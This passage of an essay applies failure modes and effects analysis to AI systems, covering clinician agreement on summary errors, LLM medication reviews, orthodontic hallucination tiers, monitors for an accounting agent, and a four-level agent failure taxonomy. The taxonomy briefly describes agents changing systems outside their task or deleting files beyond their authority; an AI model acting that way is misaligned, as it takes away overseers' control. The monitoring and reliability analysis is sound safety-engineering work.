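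They accepted 77.5% of the content. Missing information made up 15.6% of the answers, irrelevant details 4.8% and hallucinations 3.1%. But they often disagreed about which content was wrong. Over all questions, the median κ between pairs of clinicians was 0.36 (range 0.07 to 0.56). Fleiss' κ, a version for more than two raters, was only 0.221 for the content categories. It was 0.235 for hallucinations, though one might expect them to be the clearest category.

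Deschepper calls the 0.36 "moderate" in one place and "generally low" in another, and by a common convention it would only be "fair". Because the labels are used so inconsistently, Geneva's "moderate-to-substantial" can't be compared precisely with the Ghent numbers. The two groups also used different models, categories and procedures.

The same answers produced an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of 0.945, which sounds like near-perfect agreement. Deschepper attributes the gap largely to the layout questions, where nearly every answer was "yes", since such skew lowers κ while the ICC stays high. The numbers suggest a further explanation. An ICC can describe one rater or the average of a whole panel, and the average of 31 people is steady even if the individuals are not. The Spearman–Brown formula links the reliability r of one rater to the reliability R of the average of k raters:

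$$R = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

With 31 raters and a panel reliability R of 0.945, the single-rater reliability r is 0.36, the same as the median κ. For the content questions, the ICC of 0.908 implies an r of 0.24, close to the Fleiss' κ of 0.221. The published ICCs therefore probably describe the panel's combined ratings, not those of a single rater. On the questions with an r of 0.36, a hospital with two reviewers should expect a reliability of roughly 0.53, and one with eight about 0.82. The clinicians' overall verdict on each summary, from "very bad" to "very good", is less reliable still, since its ICC of 0.776 would imply an r of about 0.10.

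*Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) reports a similar gap, with an ICC of 0.867 and a Krippendorff's α (another chance-corrected measure) of 0.575. Readers of agreement figures in this field should check which statistic was used and how many raters there were.

On a typical question about the medicines section, only 69.4% of the clinicians gave the majority answer. Skew does not explain this disagreement, because the answers for this section were the most balanced of all the content. The prompt was partly responsible, since it told the model to "show temporary medication" without defining "temporary". In another case, the letter said a patient was taking vitamin D on admission but did not list it among the discharge medicines. The model listed it as "unchanged". Some clinicians called this a hallucination because the letter had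 no such entry, while others accepted it.

To settle the vitamin D case, someone has to decide what the summary *should* say when a letter doesn't mention a medicine. That is a decision about the function, the first column of the worksheet, and defining "hallucination" won't settle it. The Ghent clinicians had a manual, a demonstration and a question session, but many still did not mark errors as instructed. A trial round on a few summaries, followed by a discussion of the disagreements, would probably have exposed both problems early.

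### Agreement about harm is not evidence of harm

The Geneva result supports only the claim that trained reviewers can use the framework consistently. It does not show that a summary with a severity of 5 is more dangerous than one with a 3, because nobody followed the patients whose doctors read the summaries. Reviewers with the same training may also share a mistaken idea of what is dangerous.

*One note in three* (2026) studied three AI scribes already in use. Across two sittings, 25 of 32 severity grades matched exactly and none differed by more than one grade. But three blinded gradings disagreed on whether the scale tended to overstate or understate severity, so the study makes no claim in either direction. Hospital trials also tend to report ratings rather than outcomes. In one trial described by TechTarget, a trade publication, physicians rated 88% of AI-written discharge summaries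 as having no potential for harm. That trial also reported that the omissions did not alter immediate decisions, which is closer to an outcome, though a missing follow-up may only matter months later.

Detection is easier to check than severity because a hospital can test it directly. The hospital could plant errors in summaries, give the summaries to doctors working at their normal pace, and count how many errors the doctors catch. Reviewers' ratings are less reliable because a reviewer who rates how hard an error is to spot has already spotted it, which makes it look easier to spot than it was. Errors that every reviewer missed also get no rating.

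### Who should assign the ratings?

Using a language model to do the scoring could save the expense of expert reviewers. In *Safety Risk Analysis with Generative Large-Language Models*, Koufigar, Nguyen and colleagues had GPT-5 score radiotherapy failure modes for which a working group of medical physicists had already published consensus scores. They drew examples for the prompt from 54 failure modes and used 58 for testing. The best prompt reached a weighted κ of 0.58 for severity, 0.64 for occurrence and 0.48 for detection. The rank correlation between the model's RPNs and the experts' was 0.66.

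These figures may somewhat overstate the model's performance, since they come from the best of several prompts. Some of the others gave a κ near or below zero, and the model did badly without examples. Detection was the hardest rating, which Koufigar and colleagues attribute to its dependence on how a particular department works. A better model alone would not fix that, because it would still lack information about the department, such as whether a second physicist checks the plan.

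We also need to know how well one expert would have matched the consensus. *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization* (2026) shows why. GPT-5's judgements of factual faithfulness matched those of two radiologists with F1 scores (on a scale from 0 to 1) of 0.52 and 0.59. The radiologists matched each other at 0.54, so scores that look poor on their own were close to the level of agreement between experts.

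A model can still err consistently in one direction, and an average agreement figure doesn't show this. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a clinician regraded 20 facts that two language models had sorted into critical, supporting and peripheral. Fourteen grades matched and the other six were one step apart, giving a respectable weighted κ of 0.63. But the clinician downgraded four of the seven facts that the models had rated critical. The sample is tiny, but a bias like that would crowd ratings at the top of the severity scale, as in the Bern analysis.

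The model judge in *CliniCIRCA* had a different weakness. It reported 4.3 more errors per summary than the human annotator upheld, though it ranked the summaries in much the same order (rank correlation 0.77). Such a judge can pick out the summaries a clinician should read first, but its raw counts would badly inflate an occurrence rating. A later section explains how to correct for that.

The three ratings should therefore come from different sources. Clinicians who receive discharge summaries are best placed to rate severity, because they know what they would do with a wrong one. At least two of them should rate separately before discussing their scores, and the worksheet should keep the original scores beside the agreed one. The occurrence rating should come from counts of labelled failures. The staff who check the summaries should rate detection, preferably after a test with planted errors.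 A language model can draft all three ratings, but the team should write down its own before comparing them with the draft.

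## Medication reviews and orthodontic advice: severity rated by instance or by category

Each line of a worksheet has one severity rating, but a single failure mode can cover many different errors. A team can grade each observed error individually, as the CREOLA team did with its consequence classes, or assign one fixed grade to each type of error. Two recent medical studies differ in which method they use.

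### Medication reviews: a grade for each failure

In a medication review, a clinician checks everything a patient takes for interactions, wrong doses and missing treatments. Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, gave this task to GPT-OSS 120B, the model that also wrote the Geneva discharge summaries. They drew 300 patients from the health records of Cheshire and Merseyside. A hundred had matched an automatic indicator of risky prescribing. Another hundred matched no indicator but resembled the first hundred in age, sex, prescriptions and recent contact with their doctor. The last hundred also matched no indicator, and the model had flagged half of them as needing a change. The team excluded 23 patients, mostly for poor data, leaving 277.

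The model listed possible problems in each record and proposed remedies. An expert clinician then assessed each problem and proposal, and noted anything the model had missed. The model flagged all 206 patients who had a real problem and wrongly flagged 12 of the 71 who had none. But its output was fully correct for only 130 of the 277 patients (46.9%), because it often misidentified one of the problems or proposed the wrong remedy.

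Normand and colleagues found 178 failures in 148 patients. They distinguish failure reasons, which explain why the model failed, from failure modes, which describe how the failure appears. This is close to the valve worksheet's distinction between cause and mode. Numbers in brackets are their counts for individual modes.

| Failure reason | Failures | Failure modes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence in uncertainty | 51 | Acts without gathering information (42); misses a safety concern (9) | Withholds methotrexate without asking the specialist who manages it |
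| Protocol vs patient gap | 49 | Ignores the patient's circumstances; applies thresholds rigidly; overlooks drugs the patient could stop | Restarts four kinds of heart medicine in a frail 80-year-old near the end of her life |
| Protocol vs practice gap | 30 | Takes a combination of tablets for a duplicate; misunderstands how British healthcare works (11) | Starts insulin for a diabetic who already gets it from the hospital |
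| Coherent but factually incorrect | 25 | Invents what a drug contains (5); misjudges a drug's properties; misstates a guideline (11) | Takes a heart medicine for an opioid |
| Process blindness | 23 | Starts a drug without the necessary checks (12); stops a drug abruptly (4); stops a drug without a replacement (4) | Stops the contraceptive pill before arranging another method |

The modes would fit a worksheet well, since a pharmacist could recognise most of them in an output. The reasons are less convincing. "Coherent but factually incorrect" describes the output, so it is a mode rather than a reason. Twelve of the failures under process blindness involve acting before gathering information, which is also the main mode under overconfidence. It is also hard to see why overlooking a missing folic acid supplement should count as overconfidence.

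The reasons are also the team's interpretation, and the prompt may have caused some of the failures. It required every intervention to be specific and to resolve the problem, and it did not allow a specialist referral on its own. Normand and colleagues acknowledge that this demand for decisiveness may have contributed to the overconfidence. The prompt also gave "Stop verapamil immediately" as an example of a good answer, and the most serious failure in the study was that same recommendation. This may be a coincidence, because the patient had heart failure, which makes verapamil risky. Still, a team can rewrite a prompt and test it again, so the prompt is a more useful entry in the cause column than "overconfidence".

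Instructions alone are a weak control, though. The prompt explained that doctors often combine tablets of different strengths to reach a dose, but the model still repeatedly treated these combinations as mistakes.

### The WHO harm scale

An experienced clinician rated the severity of each failure by judging the likely outcome if someone carried out the model's recommendation without further review. The clinician used the World Health Organization's harm scale, which is part of the patient safety classification described in WHO's *The conceptual framework for the international classification for patient safety* (2009). The definitions below abridge those in *Classification of patient-safety incidents in primary care* (Cooper, Williams and colleagues, 2018).

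| Grade | Definition | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| None | No symptoms, no treatment needed | 48.3% |
| Mild | Mild symptoms, or minimal or short-lived harm; minor treatment at most | 43.5% |
| Moderate | More than minor treatment, a longer hospital stay, or long-term harm | 7.5% |
| Severe | Life-saving or other major treatment, a shorter life, or major long-term harm | One failure |
| Death | The incident probably caused death or brought it forward | None |

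The only severe grade was for the recommendation to stop verapamil. The patient was probably taking the drug to control her heart rate, so the model should have established why she was taking it before making that recommendation.

The percentages fit 147 cases, split 71, 64, 11 and 1. They don't fit 178 failures, because no whole number out of 178 comes to 43.5%. Since 147 is also the number of patients whose output was not fully correct, the clinician may have given one grade per patient, in which case a patient with two failures counts once.

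Normand and colleagues call the distribution encouraging but warn against reading much into it. A medication review mostly adjusts long-term treatment, so errors are less likely to cause sudden catastrophe than in emergency prescribing. They also report no second set of harm grades, although Cooper and colleagues expect such judgements to vary with the grader's role, knowledge and experience. *Revealing the hidden harms in end-of-life care* applied Cooper's definitions to 1,000 incident reports, and a second person coded 20% of them as a check. A similar check on the NHS failures would have required regrading only about 35.

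### Orthodontic advice: a tier for each category

Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, gave most errors a fixed severity based on their type. They asked five models 100 orthodontics questions, once each and without a search tool. Forty-five contained a false premise, such as the existence of an invented bracket system or treatment protocol. Twenty of these were directly about the invented item, and the other 25 embedded it in an otherwise realistic question.

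Allaf and Ozcan used false premises to avoid the disagreement among experts that weakens other studies of dental chatbots. Any detailed description of the uses of an appliance that does not exist must be an error, so no panel has to vote on it. Allaf and Ozcan then placed each category of error in a tier according to what a clinician who acted on it would do.

| Category | Tier | Consequence for a clinician who acts on it |
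|---|---|---|
| Fabricated clinical protocol | Clinical | May treat the patient differently |
| Outdated clinical knowledge | Clinical | May treat the patient differently |
| Fabricated appliance or device | Operational | Wastes time or money trying to obtain it |
| Unverifiable citation | Epistemic | Cannot check the claim |
| Misattributed discovery | Epistemic | Looks for the evidence in the wrong place |
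| Number without a verified source | Clinical if the number is wrong | Depends on the number |
| No expression of doubt about a false premise | None | Describes the wording, not the content |

The choice of measure makes a large difference to the results. One response can contain errors from several tiers, so the rows below overlap.

| | Responses (of 500) | Share | Range across the five models |
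|---|---|---|---|
| Any hallucination | 449 | 89.8% | 73–100% |
| Clinical tier | 65 | 13.0% | 10–16% |
| Operational tier | 98 | 19.6% | 15–23% |
| Epistemic tier | 420 | 84.0% | 66–100% |

Citations account for most of the gap between the highest overall rate, 89.8% for Llama 3.3, and the lowest, 13.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. Llama 3.3 gave 10.8 citations per response, and searches found no record of nearly half of them. Claude Opus 4.5 gave 3.0 per response, and searches found no record of 16%. Ranking models by overall rate therefore mostly ranks them by how they cite. Llama 3.3's overall rate also includes 78 responses whose only fault was a citation that the software failed to look up because of a connection error. Without those responses, its rate falls to 74.2%.

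For a team setting priorities, the clinical tier's share, 13.0%, is the more useful figure, but it depends heavily on how Allaf and Ozcan defined the tiers. They did so after the primary analysis of the same responses, but before looking at any results by tier. No outside clinician judged whether individual responses were dangerous. The placement of fabricated devices matters most. Allaf and Ozcan treat them as a waste of time, but concede that replacing a suitable appliance with one that does not exist is a clinical error. Moving fabricated devices to the clinical tier raises its share from 13.0% to 24.8%. Across the six boundaries they tried, the share ranged from 11.4% to 43.6%.

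The coding rules also largely confine the clinical tier to questions with a false premise. A response counts as a fabricated protocol only if the question contains an invented element of the right kind, the response has at least 500 characters, and it contains no phrase from a list of expressions of doubt. As a result, 60 of the 65 clinical responses came from the 45 questions with a false premise. Questions about invented concepts in skull measurement and biomechanics led to a clinical error in 70% of responses, while questions about invented cases and studies never did. The rules place errors about invented cases and studies in the epistemic tier. If Allaf and Ozcan had written more questions about invented protocols, the 13.0% would almost certainly have been higher.

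The same rules help to explain why the models look so similar. Leaving aside the expressions of doubt, only 65 responses, about 13 per model, could have counted as a fabricated protocol, and 57 of them did. (The match with the total for the clinical tier is a coincidence.) A model could therefore hardly score much worse than the others. It could have scored far better by questioning the invented protocols, but none of the five did so consistently. The test was also so small that it had only a 56% chance of detecting a true difference of 6 percentage points, the largest that Allaf and Ozcan observed. The narrow range is therefore weak evidence that the models are equally safe.

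Some of what the tiers measure belongs in the detection column. An expression of doubt may prompt the clinician to check an invented protocol, but it does not make the protocol less harmful to a patient who receives it. A false citation makes checking harder, as Allaf and Ozcan point out, so it can hide other errors in the same answer. In an FMEA, a team could rate the citation's own effect as minor and still raise the detection rating (D) on the lines for the claims it supports.

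### What each method misses

A fixed severity grade for a category hides the differences between the errors in it. Normand and colleagues describe three patients for whom the model mistook a pair of prescriptions for a duplicate. One was taking ramipril tablets of 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg to make up 3.75 mg, and the model recommended stopping the smaller one, which would have cut her dose by a third. Another was taking 2 mg and 4 mg tablets of perindopril. The model recommended a single 6 mg tablet, which does not exist, so a pharmacist would presumably have noticed the error at once. The third was pregnant, and her record listed two strengths of the antidepressant venlafaxine because one had replaced the other. The model recommended stopping both. Normand and colleagues do not publish a grade for each case, but few doctors would grade the perindopril and venlafaxine errors the same.

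Allaf and Ozcan had this problem with numerical claims. Their software flagged 53 responses that gave numbers, such as the force a brace should exert, without a verified source. They then judged each response separately and found that 9 contained a wrong value and 36 contained acceptable values without a source, while 8 could not be settled. Rating the whole category as clinical would have exaggerated the severity of most of these cases, and rating it as epistemic would have hidden the nine wrong values. They therefore moved only those nine into the clinical tier, so their study also grades by instance when a category is too mixed.

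Grading by instance captures this context, but it takes a lot of expert time. The NHS team had less than a month between finalising the system and losing access to the data, and it considered using several blinded reviewers impractical. Much of the orthodontic coding is automated, so a team can repeat it with little effort when a supplier changes the model, and compare the old and new rates using the same definitions.

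Instance grades also apply to outputs that the system may never produce again. Normand and colleagues ran the model ten times on each patient, and most patients received meaningfully different reviews from one run to the next. If the model had not flagged a patient in the original run, there was only a 62.9% chance that it would leave the patient unflagged in another. A clinician who graded a different run would have seen a different set of failures. (In the orthodontic study, clinical errors clustered strongly by question, which affects how many questions a test needs, as the section on occurrence explains.)

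Above all, a clinician cannot grade a failure that has not happened yet. The NHS model missed none of the 206 patients who needed a change, so the clinician had no miss to grade. But a worksheet for a medication reviewer must still list "does not flag a patient who needs a change" and rate its severity. With only 206 patients, the true miss rate could still be as high as 1.8%. The clinician could also see the model's output while judging each record, and may have overlooked misses by agreeing too readily when the model found nothing.

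It therefore makes sense to rate categories first and then use graded instances to correct the ratings. If the instances in a category differ widely in harm, the team can split it. "Mistakes a combination of tablets for a duplicate" could become two modes, one in which the patient loses part of a dose and one in which the patient loses the drug entirely. A pharmacist could also list in advance the drugs that are dangerous to stop suddenly, so that reviewers can classify a new error without making another clinical judgement. But each split leaves fewer errors to count in each category and adds a boundary that reviewers can disagree about.

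### The worst credible effect

When effects within a category vary in severity, FMEA usually rates the worst one. The Department of Defense defined severity this way, and *R&M Failure Modes, Effects (and Criticality) Analyses (FMEA/FMECA)*, a chapter of a defence reliability manual, has analysts judge the criticality of each failure mode by its worst case. In practice, teams often limit this to the worst *credible* effect, assuming unfavourable conditions that the system could reasonably meet during its working life, but not every conceivable series of unlucky events.

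The rule makes sense because a stuck relief valve may cause no harm for years if the tank never overheats, and an average over those years would make the valve look harmless. People who classify past incidents need a different rule. Cooper and colleagues, who developed a more detailed version of the WHO scale for primary care, tell users to record the least severe harm that is evident when the full extent is unclear. In one of their examples, a patient taking azathioprine, a drug that can damage the bone marrow, missed routine blood tests for several months. The patient came to no harm, so the incident counts as "no harm". In an FMEA, missing the tests would get a high S because bone marrow damage could go undetected. The NHS grades fall between these two approaches because they describe the likely outcome of advice that nobody followed.

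Limiting the rule to credible effects does not stop errors in generated text from clustering at the top of the severity scale, as they did in the Bern analysis. In a ten-point scale from Anderson (2001), even a minor injury scores 7, a major injury 8 and a serious injury 9. In one of the mildest-looking NHS failures, the model described an 80-year-old's blood pressure as untreated hypertension, although the clinician considered it acceptable at that age. A doctor who trusted the model might prescribe a drug to lower it, and the patient could then faint, break a hip and die of complications. Each step is credible, and almost any wrong sentence about medicine could start a similar chain of events. Rated by likely outcome, more than nine in ten of the graded NHS failures would do mild harm or none, but most would probably score 8 or more if rated by worst credible effect.

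It helps to define "credible" more strictly. A team could count only the harm that follows when the reader follows the recommendation and nobody makes a second mistake. Stopping venlafaxine would still rate high, because it can directly cause withdrawal and relapse. The smaller dose of ramipril would rate lower, because a stroke would normally require the patient's blood pressure to rise and stay high without anyone noticing. The fall is harder to classify because fainting is a known effect of such drugs, so the team would need to include some borderline examples with its rule.

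Severity ratings can also take account of safeguards. *Risk Assessment*, a guide to aviation hazards, reserves the most severe effect for cases where the whole system has no means left of influencing events and chance alone decides the outcome. Under that rule, an error that stops an antidepressant is less severe if a pharmacist would question it. This is reasonable when a single rating has to cover everything. But in a worksheet with a detection column, the pharmacist would lower both S and D, so the RPN would count the same safeguard twice.

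A better solution is to base S on the worst credible effect and record how often the failure mode leads to that effect, which the criticality formula calls β. Suppose a mode occurs in 10% of medication reviews and its worst credible effect is serious injury, but reviewers expect that injury in only one of 50 graded instances. β is then 0.02, and about 0.2% of medication reviews would lead to serious injury if nobody intervened. The worksheet still shows that serious injury is possible, without treating every instance as if it would cause one.

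Estimating β takes many graded instances because severe ones are rare. The NHS study has only one severe case across all its failure modes, far too few to estimate β for each mode. Grading errors by their likely outcome also tends to make β too low. If ten errors each carry a 5% chance of severe harm, a clinician will probably grade all ten as mild, and the estimated β will be zero. Reviewers should therefore record both the outcome they expect from each error and their estimate of the chance of the worst credible outcome.

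## An accounting agent: using severity classes to sort failures in operation

A system in daily use can produce far more warnings than anyone could grade one by one. One way to use FMEA on a running system is to agree on the severity of each type of failure in advance, as Allaf and Ozcan did with their tiers, and let software sort the warnings as they arrive. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, tried this on an agent (a language model system that takes several steps and acts through tools) that checks a company's financial documents for an audit.

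### Monitors and severity levels

Small programs called monitors identify the problems by examining the records of each run after the agent has finished. A run is one pass through a company's documents. Boston and colleagues want monitors to assess quality (whether the result is correct), suitability (whether the agent did the task appropriately) and efficiency (whether the result was worth the time, computing cost and human checking). An agent that reaches the right answer but skips a required verification step does well on quality but badly on suitability.

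The monitors also differ in scope. A within-run monitor looks at the documents in a single run, a cross-run monitor compares a whole run with the other runs, and a structural monitor checks whether the parts of the system fit together, for instance whether the agent processed as many documents as it received. Most of the monitors are statistical and use a z-score:

$$z = \frac{x - \bar{x}}{s}$$

Here x is the measurement, x̄ the average of the group and s its standard deviation. Most monitors raise a finding when z passes 2 in the unfavourable direction. In a normal distribution, about 2.3% of values do. For some timing measurements the threshold is 3. But a run typically has ten documents, and in a group of ten no value can lie more than 2.85 standard deviations from an average that includes it. One within-run monitor with a threshold of 3 raised no findings, and by this formula it could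 never have raised one.

Each finding gets one of four severity levels, which determine the response.

| Level | Failure | Response |
|---|---|---|
| L1, Catastrophic | Compromises the whole process | Stop automated processing and escalate at once |
| L2, Critical | Produces materially wrong results or misses significant findings | A person reviews the result before anyone relies on it |
| L3, Marginal | Produces degraded but usable results | Check samples periodically |
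| L4, Negligible | Has minimal impact | Handle automatically or defer |

The names come from the US Department of Defense's system safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), which is still current in an amended version, the Air Force's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023). It covers accidental death, injury, and damage to equipment or the environment. Boston and colleagues replaced these with consequences for an audit, which is sensible because the staff then know what to do about each level.

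The standard combines severity with probability in a matrix, much as CREOLA does. Boston and colleagues add a third factor, exposure, meaning the breadth of the impact. They leave out detection, which makes sense for failures that a monitor has already found but leaves nowhere to record failures that no monitor is designed to detect.

### The experiment

The audit task is to look for debts that a company failed to record and for events after the end of the financial year that affect its accounts. Auditors cannot use clients' documents for controlled experiments, so the team generated 120 sets of documents for fictional manufacturing companies. Each set has ten related files, including invoices, purchase orders, shipping documents and bank statements.

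Twenty sets contain no planted errors, and the other 100 contain one each. The errors are wrong totals, wrong unit prices, mismatched quantities, mismatched supplier details and dates in an implausible order. Each of the five types comes at four levels of difficulty, with five sets for each combination. The team also ran a clean version for each of the 100 companies whose set contains an error, making 220 runs in total.

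The agent had two known defects, both in the connections between its parts. It identified each document's type on arrival but did not pass the type to the next stage, which therefore read every document as an invoice. The stage that should have compared documents received no related documents. As a result, the agent reported nothing wrong with any document and missed all 100 planted errors.

| What the monitor checks | Scope | Findings | Level |
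|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the document supports the extracted values | Within-run | 10,057 | L3 |
| Other measures of quality (two monitors) | Within-run | 79 | L3 |
| Whether one stage takes an unusual share of the time | Cross-run | 74 | L3 |
| Whether the run extracted less than other runs | Cross-run | 23 | L2 |
| Whether the number of documents matches the number declared | Structural | 220 | L2 |
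| **Total** | | **10,453** | |

The software sent the 10,210 findings at L3 to automatic tracking and the 243 at L2 to people. Boston and colleagues present this as a 43-fold reduction in findings that need human attention.

### Constant and variable findings

Boston and colleagues use the coefficient of variation (CV) to tell constant defects from variable ones. It is the standard deviation of the number of findings per run, divided by the average:

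$$CV = \frac{s}{\bar{x}}$$

The monitor for unsupported values raised an average of 45.7 findings per run with a standard deviation of 1.0, a coefficient of variation (CV) of 0.02. The document count raised exactly one finding in every run, a CV of 0. The cross-run monitors averaged 0.44 findings with a standard deviation of 0.55, a CV of 1.25. A team can calculate these figures without knowing which documents contain errors, and in a live system it usually won't know.

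If the unsupported values had occurred independently and at random, an average of 45.7 would normally come with a CV of about 0.15. The CV of 0.02 therefore suggests that the failures have a cause that produces nearly the same ones every time, which in this case is the invoice template.

The CV of 1.25 is much less informative, because rare findings almost always have a high CV. If a monitor raises at most one finding per run, with probability p, its CV is √((1 − p)/p). The cross-run monitors raised findings in 41% of runs, usually one at a time. A p of 0.41 gives a CV of 1.20, so the 41% rate accounts for nearly all of the 1.25.

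A high CV also doesn't show that the system behaves randomly, because a consistent defect can produce one. For example, a defect that cuts off the end of every long document would affect a given document the same way each time, but the number of findings would still vary between runs whose documents differ in length. To tell random behavior from the effect of different documents, a team has to run the same documents several times.

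### What reached the human reviewers

Of the 243 findings sent to people, 220 were false alarms. The test environment had counted hidden files created by Apple's operating system, so it gave the document count as 20 instead of ten. Boston and colleagues disclose this in a footnote and calculate that the reduction is 445-fold without these findings. But in their discussion they describe the discrepancy as documents lost between two stages, although the agent had processed all ten.

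The monitor compared the two numbers correctly, and anyone who looked into the first alarm would probably have found the hidden files quickly. The other 219 alarms would have added nothing. The 10,057 unsupported values also come from one defect, so those after the first would have added nothing either. Merging each group into a single item would have left 178 items, fewer than the 243 that severity sorting left for people. The method includes a step for grouping similar failures, but the reported reduction counts every finding separately.

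More seriously, the invoice template never reached a person. Its findings were all L3, so the software only tracked them. An unsupported value may well be a marginal problem in isolation, but that is the local effect. The end effect was an agent that could not do its job, and missing significant findings is L2 by Boston and colleagues' own definition. They advise organisations to deploy monitoring early because "the first thing it finds is the most important thing to fix". In this experiment, a team that worked only through the escalated findings would have investigated hidden files and left the template alone. (The researchers knew about the template beforehand, so they were not relying on the sorting to find it.)

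Boston and colleagues suggested a severity level for each monitor in advance, and every finding came out at its monitor's level, so the severity levels were not a result of the experiment either. They report that 24% of cross-run findings were critical, but only because the L2 monitor, whose findings were all critical, raised 23 findings and the L3 monitor raised 74. The grouping is also uncertain, since they list the L3 monitor as within-run when describing the monitors and as cross-run in the results. If it belongs with the within-run monitors, all the cross-run findings are critical. Their claim that a monitor's scope determines the severity of what it finds therefore has little support.

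Fixed levels are still a reasonable choice for routine sorting if the team bases them on the end effect. The alternative is to grade each error in context. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had a language model read the record of each run and score the errors from 0 to 10. Those scores depend on another model's judgement. Boston and colleagues deliberately avoided model judges so that variation in the scoring would not be confused with variation in the agent.

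The software also sorted by severity alone. Boston and colleagues explain that estimating probability and breadth requires information from real use, which a synthetic test of one system cannot supply. But they did know how often each monitor raised findings, and the unsupported values occurred in every run. A rule that included probability, as CREOLA's matrix does, could have ranked them higher.

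The other 23 escalated findings are hard to assess. They mark runs that extracted unusually little compared with the others. If the measurements were normally distributed, about five of 220 runs would pass that threshold by chance, so 23 is more than expected, but the measurements may not be. Boston and colleagues attribute the findings to the missing connections and do not report checking individual runs. This kind of monitor also cannot detect a failure that affects all runs equally, because no run would stand out.

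Four of the five researchers work for Reins AI, a company in this business, and they report no data from live systems. They do report several unfavorable results, including the hidden files and the failure of their main hypothesis about the planted errors.

### Why the planted errors did not show

The results did not support that hypothesis, which was that variation in the findings would distinguish runs with planted errors from clean ones. Among the 100 companies with both kinds of run, the monitors behaved the same way whether or not the documents contained an error. Boston and colleagues conclude that the integration defects masked the errors. If the agent reads a bank statement as an invoice, it produces the same stream of unsupported values whether the amounts on the statement are right or wrong.

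This is plausible, but the monitors might have missed the errors even in a system that was working properly. The monitors Boston and colleagues describe check whether values appear in the document, how much the agent extracted, how many documents it processed and how long it took. An invoice with a wrong total can be normal by all these measures. The agent was supposed to notice wrong totals, but the stage that should have compared the documents had nothing to compare. There may therefore have been no signal for other findings to obscure.

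A simple test would be to repair the two connections and run the same documents again. Boston and colleagues predict that unsupported values would fall from 45.7 per run to nearly zero, and that monitoring could begin to detect errors in the agent's output. Once the system was mature, the team would track its reliability over time. They have tested only the first of these three stages and describe the other two as a hypothesis.

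They expect a defect to mask other errors completely only when it affects every input in the same way. If it affects only some inputs, such as documents too long for the model, errors in the other inputs should remain visible.

### Adding the connections to the taxonomy

Defects of this kind are common. Shao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Correctly Integrated into Software Systems?*, define an integration failure as one in which each component works on its own but the combination fails. In practice, they count a problem as an integration failure if developers could reduce it by changing only how the components interact, without retraining the model or repairing someone else's software. Both of the accounting agent's defects meet this condition.

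Shao and colleagues examined 100 open-source applications as they stood in May 2024 and found 546 defects of 18 types. Of these applications, 77 had more than three types of defect, 85 could exceed the amount of text the model accepts, and 45 retrieved imprecise information from their document stores. These figures show how many applications have a defect, not how often it causes a failure. A team can therefore use the list of defect types to look for causes, but can't take occurrence ratings from it.

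Where a failure appears is often a poor guide to its cause. *LIDL* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026), a study of 146 defects, describes an assistant that searched the web when users asked "What can you do?" The behaviour suggested a fault in the code that chooses which part of the assistant should answer, but the cause was a missing prompt for questions about the assistant itself. *LIDL* sorts the defects into four groups: prompts and context, data exchange with the model, tools, and the configuration of the whole system. These groups make a useful checklist for the cause column.

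For an auditor who reads the agent's report, the failure mode is "does not report a mismatch", and the lost document type is a cause. But the team that builds the agent can also treat each connection as an item with its own function and failure mode, much as an engineer analyses a valve separately from the tank. (A taxonomy for agents in general needs further levels, which the next section covers.) For the accounting agent, the extra lines might look like this:

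| Function of the connection | Failure mode | Effect on the agent | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass on the document type | The type does not arrive | The agent reads every document as an invoice | Send one document of each type and inspect the extracted values |
| Supply related documents for comparison | No documents arrive | The agent cannot find mismatches between documents | Send an invoice and an order with very different quantities |
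| Pass on every document | Some documents do not arrive | The agent checks only part of the accounts | Compare the file names at both ends |

These tests take little effort compared with 220 runs, and a team should do them before it rates errors in the output. While the connections were broken, the agent missed every planted error, whatever its type or difficulty. All 20 combinations would have received the highest occurrence rating, and the team could not have told which errors are hard for the agent to detect.

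## Agents and groups of agents: a taxonomy in four levels

The accounting agent missed every planted error because of two broken connections, a failure that a list of errors in text would not include. Agents can also take actions that nobody authorised or rely on information they stored months ago, and a group of agents can lose a fact while passing it along. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, propose an "AI-FMEA" for all of these, with twelve failure modes sorted into four levels.

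### The four levels

| Level | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical component | The model, its data, the document search or the infrastructure produces a bad result | A consultancy's report for the Australian government cites works that do not exist |
| 2. Operational loop | The agent's cycle of observing, planning and acting breaks down, even if each output looks plausible | An agent repeats a failed request without limit |
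| 3. Agentic conduct | The agent's actions breach its authority or its rules on safety, privacy or honesty | An agent changes a system outside its assigned task |
| 4. Network and governance | The way agents are connected or supervised produces the failure | A coordinating agent shortens another agent's report and drops the critical fact |

Level 2 covers whether the agent carried out its checks and stopped when it should have, and level 3 covers whether its actions stayed within its authority. An agent that skips a required check fails at level 2 even if its next action is permitted. An agent with overly broad credentials can follow every step of its procedure and still delete a file it had no authority to touch, which is a level 3 failure.

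Pan and colleagues recommend writing each agent a standard operating procedure, as an employer would for a junior operator. The procedure lists the tools and targets the agent may use, the actions it must not take, the actions a person must confirm, and the conditions under which it must stop or ask for help. Separate software that the agent cannot override must enforce these limits. The procedure also helps with the FMEA itself because it defines what "as required" means for an agent, as the pressure limit does for the relief valve.

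### How an outdated procedure gets through

Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves a superseded procedure. The language model presents it as current, and the technician accepts it and acts incorrectly, although no part seems to have failed when examined separately. For example, a manufacturer might have lowered the tightening torque for a bolt while the old procedure was still in the document store.

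The search function returns the text that best matches the technician's question. The old procedure matches as closely as the new one, so the search is working as designed when it returns the old one. The model then summarises that procedure accurately. A check for invented content finds nothing, because every sentence has a source. The technician follows a clear instruction from a tool the employer provided for this purpose, and overtightens the bolt.

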